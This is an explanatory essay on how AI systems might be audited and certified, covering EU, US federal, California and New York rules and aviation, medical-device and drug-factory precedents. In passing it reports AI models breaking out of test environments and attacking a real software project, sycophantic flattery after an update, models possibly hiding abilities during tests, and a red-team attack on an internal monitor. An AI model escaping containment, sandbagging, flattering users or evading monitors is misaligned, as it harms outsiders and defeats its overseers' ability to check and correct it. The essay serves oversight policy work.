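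The EU AI Act's strictest ordinary duties apply to "high-risk" systems. One group of these systems is defined by particular uses in eight areas, such as hiring, education and policing. In seven of the eight, the developer examines its own quality system and technical documentation, confirms that its design process matches them, and declares that the system conforms, all without outside involvement.

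The eighth area is biometrics, which includes recognising people by their faces. A developer that has fully applied official European standards may assess itself, but otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. That body can obtain the training data and run its own tests. If these and other checks can't establish whether the system complies, it can examine the model's weights. It must audit the developer's quality system periodically, and its certificate lasts at most four years.

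The other group is AI in products that already need outside assessment, and it follows the product's assessment procedure. Gas appliances are on the list, so a cooker that used a learned model to detect when the flame has gone out could still go through batch testing. An inspector who tested 80 of these cookers would check a different valve each time, but the program would be the same in all of them.

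The AI Act's own procedures don't include batch tests of identical copies. That makes some sense, but it means they can miss serving faults like Anthropic's in August 2025. The Act requires developers to monitor high-risk systems in use and lets notified bodies run extra tests during their audits, but no outsider has to sample each release or serving configuration.

Nobody yet knows how well these procedures work. Technical standards were late, so amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

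### When a change reopens the assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes the developer described in advance don't count, so a system can keep learning within those limits.

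This definition is difficult to apply to a learned model. Someone has to test the changed system to know whether a change affects compliance, and that testing is much of what a new assessment would involve. In most high-risk areas the developer makes that judgement alone. Small changes can also add up, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties, as a rough threshold, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The insecure-code training that made GPT-4o misbehave used a tiny fraction of that.

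### General-purpose models in Europe

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed continuing duties on developers of general-purpose models, but it doesn't require a certificate for the models. The duties are heaviest for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

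The 2025 Code of Practice spells out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, though the duties behind it are not. Signatories commit to:

- run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, set by time, computing or stage of training;
- complete a full risk assessment and a report before putting the model on the market;
- update the report when a change undermines its reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models;
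- bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find qualified people.

The EU AI Act is the closest thing in force to a legally required staged audit, although the developer does most of the checking. In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce developers' duties under the Act. The Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model.

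The duties are weakest for models used only internally. They apply to models on the European market, and the Act's preamble largely exempts a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes. The Code's checks during development should cover a model the company later sells in Europe, but may never apply to one it keeps for its own researchers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

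The United States has no federal law requiring audits of AI developers. The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues. It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill sorts developers by size. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, and the money is counted over the previous 36 months:

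| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report at or before each release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | An outside audit every year; a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
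| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework, while the verifier assesses whether the framework is good enough. If a company promised to test its models for hacking skill once a year and did so, the auditor would have to pass it, but the verifier could object that once a year is not often enough.

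The verifier's standard is hard to apply, however. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose the benefits are worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent. A verifier who can only place that chance between 0.1 and 5 per cent cannot tell whether the model passes, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that a verifier's uncertainty may be at least that wide.

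The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will correct, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether the planned corrections are adequate. The government receives the developer's response and the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original report.

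Between regular reports, a verifier must notify the government within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, if the corrections it recommended are no longer enough, or if something the developer told the government has become inaccurate. This would write into law Brundage and colleagues' idea that audit conclusions should lapse. For example, a verifier could have to withdraw a finding like METR's that Anthropic's risk was low if the developer built a much stronger model.

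But the seven days start when the verifier reaches that conclusion, not when the model changes. The bill requires the developer to grant access on request but doesn't expressly require it to tell the verifier about each new internal model, so the verifier may not know that there is a model to ask for. Regulations could fill this gap, and the quarterly summaries of internal use would help if the government passed them to the verifier.

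Under the bill, the verifier cannot halt work but must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

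The FRONTIER Act defines "substantial modification" differently from the EU AI Act. It means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An update like the GPT-4o one fits this definition poorly because it altered the weights but not the way customers received the model. Officials would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. Sycophancy would still fall outside the bill's main concern, since "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

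The largest developers would also have plenty of time to prepare. Rules for licensing verifiers are due 180 days after enactment, and the developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If that licence came the day the rules were due, the deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment.

### California, New York and the White House

California has regulated auditors before requiring audits. Neither of the laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 requires a developer to get an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from auditing compliance with the state's AI laws from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Nobody may audit work for which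 they were materially responsible at the company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary, state-approved class of "independent verification organizations".

A company may still want an audit, because under SB 813 having had one is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm its model caused. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the procedures for verifiers to apply and 1 December 2027 for the register of auditors.

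The order also called for recommendations on further measures, which Newsom published on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main ones, including independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The recommendations are not binding unless legislators turn them into law.

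The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced on 29 July, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. From 2029, the verifier would need state accreditation. Like the federal yearly audit, the review would mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, but the verifier would also judge whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the findings. METR found omissions in Anthropic's public risk report, which shows why redactions and public statements are worth checking.

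The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says the Act targets frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The White House has preferred a voluntary agreement, which President Trump called morally binding but which creates no legal duty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September. Each company should have internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and no single testing method.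 The agreement also sets no date for the outside check.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive outlines legislation that would act earlier than any of these (Amodei, 2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the proposal includes a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. No legislature has adopted the proposal. Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily, including delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

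| Rule or proposal | When it calls for a check | Who outside the company could stop the work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, some biometric systems | Before sale, then periodically | A notified body, by refusing a certificate | Law, applying from December 2027 |
| AI Act and Code, general-purpose models | During development, before sale, then every six months for the most capable | The Commission | Law in force; the Code is voluntary |
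| FRONTIER Act | At release, and every three, six and twelve months | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Bill |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Never compulsory | Nobody | Law, with deadlines from 2027 to 2029 |
| New York's A. 11636 | Every year | Nobody | Bill |
| White House accord | No date set | Nobody | Voluntary promise |
| Amodei's outline | Before training and internal use | The government | Proposal |

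### At release or at fixed intervals?

Release is a natural time for a check because developers already test models and publish reports then. A company that wants to start selling also has a strong reason to cooperate, as Volkswagen eventually did.

But the same pressure makes the work worse. If a company cannot launch a model without a report, its staff will finish the report on time, even if it is thin. The people who write it are usually the safety researchers whose judgement the company needs most that week. A rule about releases also implies that a model is harmless until somebody can buy it, although a company's own researchers may have been using it for months, with wide access to the company's systems. And if releasing a model triggers scrutiny, a developer has a reason to keep its best models to itself.

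Moving the check to the start of internal use deals with the delay but makes the rush worse, because staff want a new model as soon as it is useful. It is also hard to say when internal use begins, because developers try out checkpoints while training continues, and any of those checkpoints might be useful for writing code.

Reports at fixed intervals avoid most of this. No launch depends on them, and they can cover every model a company has, released or not. Their weakness is that they can be slow to catch a sudden change. If a dangerous ability appears at a random time, the average wait until the next report is half the interval, which is about six weeks for quarterly reports and three months for six-monthly ones. A model that a company uses for two months and then replaces has a two in three chance of being in use on a quarterly reporting date, but only a one in three chance on a six-monthly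 one. The report can cover models no longer in use if the company kept the records, but by then the company has already taken the risk.

Auditing at intervals means judging the next model by evidence about the last. That is reasonable while progress is steady and safeguards have a margin to spare, but an interval that is safe now may not stay safe. METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration in progress at Anthropic. With that acceleration, an inspector who used to come every six months would have to come about every 14 weeks to keep the amount of progress between inspections from growing.

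Amodei's waiting period would remove the incentive to rush the assessment, because when a wait has a fixed length, finishing early doesn't bring the next step any closer. The wait would also slow development. With 60 to 90 days between generations, a company using each model to help build the next could complete at most four to six generations a year, even if training took no time.

The best arrangement probably combines a thorough review at fixed intervals, a short confirmation at release that the reviewed safeguards are in place, and a duty to reopen the review when something important changes. The European Code and the FRONTIER Act both come close to this, although the American bill relies heavily on the verifier to notice such changes.

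### Harm before release

The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for waiting until release to audit a model. They include the four break-ins by Claude models and Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. Mascellino reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models reached outside their environments.

The models in these cases were being tested, not serving customers. A law that only required an evaluation before release would have made such tests compulsory without making them any safer. It would have been more useful to confirm that the environment was sealed before the test began. That is a natural hold point, and the check takes little effort because a network connection is far easier to inspect than a model's intentions.

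The FRONTIER Act covers this situation only in part. Handing a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so the release report isn't due. The bill does require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Those incidents include loss of control of a model, but the bill doesn't define loss of control, so it's unclear whether a break-in that did modest damage during a test would count. California's order asked for a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control, and the November recommendations would cut the state's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

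These cases show that outsiders can be harmed before release, a stage that many audit rules don't cover, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is at that stage.

### The case against licences and compulsory audits

The software industry's main complaint is that California's laws fragment AI regulation. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that they create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A developer might have to pay several auditors to answer nearly the same question for different governments. SB 813 allows some reuse of earlier audits, which should reduce duplication within California. OpenAI supported both laws.

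Licensing can also shrink the already small pool of verifiers. Most of the leading experts on frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or depend on those companies for access, so a strict independence test could exclude many of the best candidates. Evidently to address this risk, the FRONTIER Act would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and the barriers to entry.

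The bill's incentives may also distort what licensed verifiers write. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. The safest course is to recommend many corrections, which would make the few important ones harder to see. Verifiers also face pressure to recommend fewer. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR describes "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

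California's advisers suggest that officials assign the evaluations instead of letting companies hire their own auditors. Anthropic proposed something similar in a policy framework it published earlier in 2026, which includes a rating and assignment system for evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. The experiment in Gujarat supports the idea, although assignment was only one of the four changes tested there.

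A deeper objection is that compulsory audits will produce paperwork. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but can't see how to specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows the framework it wrote for the law may learn very little. A clean result might even do harm if it reassures a court or the public, as TÜV's certificates did for PIP's implants. This is a good argument against audits that only check compliance with a company's own framework, but it is weaker when verifiers may judge the framework itself.

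Thresholds based on size also have critics. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a broader AI bill, saying it applied strict standards to large models without adequately considering whether they were used in risky settings. The FRONTIER Act also selects developers by computing power and money. Officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model trained with a cheaper method might fall outside the law.

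Some politicians think no audit would be enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's outline by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would also need inspectors, who would have to work during training to judge whether an unfinished model was about to become that powerful.

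## Where certification methods stop fitting learned systems

Certification checks a product against a written requirement, so a law that requires it depends on someone being able to write that requirement. Ordinary certification also assumes that engineers know the conditions in which the product will work and can approve its parts separately, and that the product will not change after approval. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and drug factories have spent several years working out how far trained models can meet these assumptions. They have made the most progress with models that do one narrow job.

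### Why nobody can trace a weight to a requirement

DO-178C relies on reviewers being able to trace airborne software to its requirements. If a programmer wrote a rule for spotting other aircraft against cloud in a camera image, a reviewer could read the rule and ask which requirement it served. A neural network trained to spot aircraft may have millions of weights, which training adjusted together to reduce errors on example images. No reviewer can point to the weights that detect aircraft against cloud, or show that none of the weights does something the requirements don't call for.

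The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a learned system's behaviour "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". Much of what the system is required to do is defined by its training images and the labels people gave them. An inspector therefore has to check the data and the training as well as the finished system.

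### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls this kind of inspection learning assurance. In the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA defines it as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements and handle inputs that were not in its training data.

Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA traces its replacement, a W, to a 2020 project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. The extra peak in the middle is a check on the trained model before anyone installs it. In outline, the developer works through six steps:

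1. It states what the model must do and in what conditions, such as altitude, time of day, brightness and the blur from a vibrating camera. These ranges make up the operational design domain.
2. It collects and labels examples, records their origin, and checks that they cover the domain in realistic proportions. It splits them into three independent sets, for training, for adjusting the training and for the final test.
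3. It trains the model.
4. It tests the trained model on the third set of examples.
5. It converts the model into the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware and tests that version too, since the conversion can change some answers.
6. It checks the finished component against the original requirements.

A developer can check whether the data covers the domain by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. Six conditions with ten ranges each make a million boxes, and a seventh makes ten million. The developer can leave out impossible combinations, but some conditions don't divide into ranges. EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and expects experts to judge most cases individually.

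Training can also produce new requirements that don't follow from the original ones. EASA wants developers to pass these back to the people assessing the safety of the whole system. Boeing failed to do the equivalent when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

EASA admits that developers may be unable to explain a model fully, and that the design of the surrounding system may have to deal with the remaining risk. At first, it will not accept machine learning at the two most demanding assurance levels. It allows models trained without labelled examples only at the level where a failure has minor effects.

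Daedalean's traffic detector, which warns pilots of other aircraft nearby, is the main practical trial. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that by June 2025 EASA and the FAA had completed two of four stage audits for certifying it at the third of the five levels. The company expected approval by the end of 2025. In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, wrote that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said nobody had begun a practical test of the new concepts before this project.

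Gouverneur told Scerri, an aviation journalist, that the company locks the algorithm after checking it on separate data, so it doesn't learn in flight and improves only through periodic updates. Locking gives the regulator a stable product to approve, but it doesn't make the weights easier to interpret.

The rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also drafted a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that work without a person present.

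Industry is writing a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, to go with the rules. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, began work in 2019. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

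### Approving a medical device's future updates

A locked model can't improve when its maker obtains better data. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described there without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

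The FDA's guidance, which it finalised for AI devices in December 2024, asks for three documents:

- a description of the specific changes, for instance retraining the model to work with a new scanner;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, including the pass marks;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

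The last requirement addresses a weakness in both the MAX's approval and OpenAI's sycophantic update, where changes that each looked acceptable caused harm when combined.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software tells people without ultrasound training how to move the probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients. Heart specialists judged the pictures from 237 of the patients good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that states how large a future change can be before it might significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For changes within that limit, the protocol must give the measurements, pass marks and methods of analysis.

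This works because each new version is tested on a question that specialists can answer by looking at the pictures. A manufacturer could retrain the model several times and still compare every version with the one the FDA approved. But the FDA doesn't review each result before release, so the arrangement depends on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and keep records that inspectors can examine later.

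### Which models may inspect medicines

In July 2025, European regulators proposed stricter requirements for drug factories in a draft of *Annex 22* to the manufacturing rules of PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. PIC/S also put the draft out for consultation. It covers AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

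For those uses, the draft allows only models that are static, meaning they don't learn while in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. A model that rejects cracked vials could qualify. The draft also excludes generative AI, including large language models. Factories could use generative AI for less important work if a qualified person made sure its output was suitable.

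For the models it permits, the draft would require the factory to set pass marks before testing, at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. Anyone who has seen the test data could help train the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The test must also include enough examples of every relevant subgroup, such as each type of defect. By the rule of three, a factory that wanted 95 per cent confidence that its model misses no more than 1 per cent of cracked vials would need to test it on about 300 cracked vials without a miss. For ten types of defect, it would need about 3,000 faulty vials, and the draft discourages using generative AI to create test data.

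*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) explains why language models fit these tests badly. A factory can't prove that the test questions are new to a model without knowing what the model was trained on. The model's explanation of an answer may have been generated afterwards. The probability it assigns to the next word is also different from the probability that its answer is true.

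The distinction between deterministic and variable models is of limited help in certification. A developer can make a language model almost deterministic by always taking the likeliest next word and fixing the order of the arithmetic. An inspector could then reproduce any answer, but would be no better at predicting the answer to an untested question. Testers can measure a slightly random model quite well if it has a simple task and a small range of inputs.

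Regulators may drop the distinction. The draft attracted about 1,300 comments, according to European Medicines Agency meeting notes (EMA, 2026). Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. In May, EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would consider whether to judge a model by its impact on the product instead of its type.

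EMA then held a workshop on generative AI on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the workshop's questions, including whether guardrails can reliably contain invented data and whether generative AI should be kept out of some critical decisions whatever the safeguards. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027 as the publication date for the annex.

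### A model that anyone can use for anything

The traffic detector, the ultrasound guide and the vial inspector each have a narrow task, a describable range of inputs and answers that an expert can mark. A general-purpose model has none of these. Describing each request by just 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains computer code or asks for medical advice, would give over a million combinations and still omit most of what matters about a request. Users also connect the model to tools and data that its developer has never seen.

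An organisation can avoid much of this problem by restricting what it uses the model for. A hospital that used a language model only to turn dictated notes into a standard form could collect typical notes, decide what a correct form looks like and count the errors. A regulator could then approve the model for that use alone. The FDA has authorised narrow models on this basis, and both EASA and Annex 22 rely on it.

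Restrictions work only if somebody enforces them, as Anthropic's disabled filters against biological weapons showed. Another common restriction is to have a person check every output, but EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little. The hospital's approval would also not cover the developer's main product, a chatbot for the general public.

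### Certifying less than the whole model

Nobody can fully specify what a good chatbot should do, even in a single conversation, whereas a traffic detector is right if there is an aircraft where it reports one. A developer's rules can discourage sycophancy, but no rule can state exactly how encouraging an answer may be before it becomes flattery. Adding rules creates conflicts, for instance between respecting a user's wishes and protecting the user from harm. A certificate that a model follows an incomplete set of rules gives a buyer very little information about how the model behaves in situations the rules don't cover.

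A certificate doesn't have to cover everything to be useful. A car's emissions approval, for example, doesn't cover its brakes. An auditor of an AI system could likewise assess a narrow claim about a named risk, such as the claim that a model with its safeguards on doesn't significantly help people with basic training in biology make a particular pathogen. Testers can define the people, the task and the comparison group. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors concentrate on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

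METR's reviews of Anthropic have already reached a conclusion about one named risk without a complete specification of good behaviour. Apollo's planned assessment at OpenAI will be a harder test of this approach because Apollo will also have to judge how OpenAI trained its models, whereas METR relied mainly on the models' limits.

A list of risks can omit the one that matters. It can also include a risk that nobody tests for, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI.

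### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, built from narrow claims, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to identify the hazards and show with evidence how it controls them, and the regulator looks for gaps. This approach suits a new technology because the regulator doesn't have to write a detailed design standard first.

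For an AI model, the main claim might be that using it inside the company for the next six months will not cause a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause one, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The developer would then break each argument into smaller claims and attach evidence, such as test results or records of attacks on the safeguards.

An argument becomes less reliable as it depends on more claims. If a case needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95 per cent likely, there is only a 77 per cent chance that all five are. Adding a second argument can greatly reduce the risk of error. If either argument would be enough, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. However, arguments about AI often share assumptions. A model that hides its abilities and intentions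 during tests could undermine both the claim that it can't cause harm and the claim that it wouldn't try.

Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report was close to a safety case, and its structure let METR check the assumptions separately. METR's objections helped improve the report, but publishing it didn't oblige Anthropic to fix the weak points in its argument before using the models.

A bad safety case can make people less careful. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had failed to deal properly with the danger of fuel near a very hot air duct. AI developers face the same temptation to assume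 safety when they write a case for a model they already want to release, so the reviewer's job is to look for ways the conclusion could be false.

### Dividing the system when the model won't divide

Aircraft certification relies on breaking a system into parts. EASA keeps this approach by placing a learned model inside a defined component and surrounding it with conventional software and hardware. A regulator can't divide the inside of a general-purpose model this way, because the model uses the same weights to write code and to give advice about marriage. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it worse at both. A regulator also can't approve the training data one batch at a time, because batches that are each good on their own can together produce a faulty model.

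Developers can, however, divide the system around the model into separate barriers, such as limits on the files it can open, filters on its outputs and a separate monitor that examines its actions. An auditor can then measure how much harm each barrier stops. But barriers that tend to fail on the same cases give much less protection together than their separate results suggest, as with separately written flight software. A monitor built from a copy of the model is especially likely to share the model's blind spots.

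METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring showed that outsiders can inspect a barrier separately and help improve it. The exercise couldn't establish how often the monitor would catch a capable model trying to evade it.

### Plenty of use, few recognised failures

Makers of pumps and valves can base a failure rate on years of records from nearly identical products. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and the old model's record doesn't automatically apply to the new one. But a popular chatbot gets far more use than an airliner. If it has 100 million conversations in a day without a particular kind of failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of that failure is below about one in 33 million.

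That estimate assumes somebody would notice every failure. If reviewers and complaints reveal only one failure in 1,000, the same clean day shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 33,000. Software can count mentions of goblins, but Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025 were much harder to recognise. Monitoring after release is therefore a good way to control frequent harms that are recognisable and reversible, but not to learn the probability of a catastrophe, because the first recorded failure would be the catastrophe.

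The way people use a model also changes. A month of safe conversations gives limited evidence about the next month if users have since connected the model to their email or bank accounts. EASA and Annex 22 address this by asking companies to watch for inputs outside the conditions they originally defined, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such boundary.

### Can approval keep up with weekly changes?

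The committee writing ED-324 has worked for seven years without publishing the standard, while GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year. A standard that governs the developer's process can outlast many models, but someone still has to decide whether each update needs a new assessment.

The FDA's change control plans could work for some of these updates. A developer might get advance approval to move a model to a new kind of chip if its answers matched those from the old servers closely enough. It might also get approval to edit a system prompt if the new version passed a fixed set of evaluations. In both cases the regulator could define the change narrowly and compare the product before and after.

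Retraining a model to make it more capable is much harder to approve in advance, because the retraining is meant to add abilities that the old tests may not measure. A plan could require new tests whenever the model exceeded a stated level of ability, but this would be closer to a new assessment than to advance approval.

No regulator appears to have approved a change control plan for a general-purpose model. Anthropic's checks on changes to Claude Code's system prompt resemble such a plan in some ways, but Anthropic itself wrote the procedure, runs the tests and can change the pass marks.
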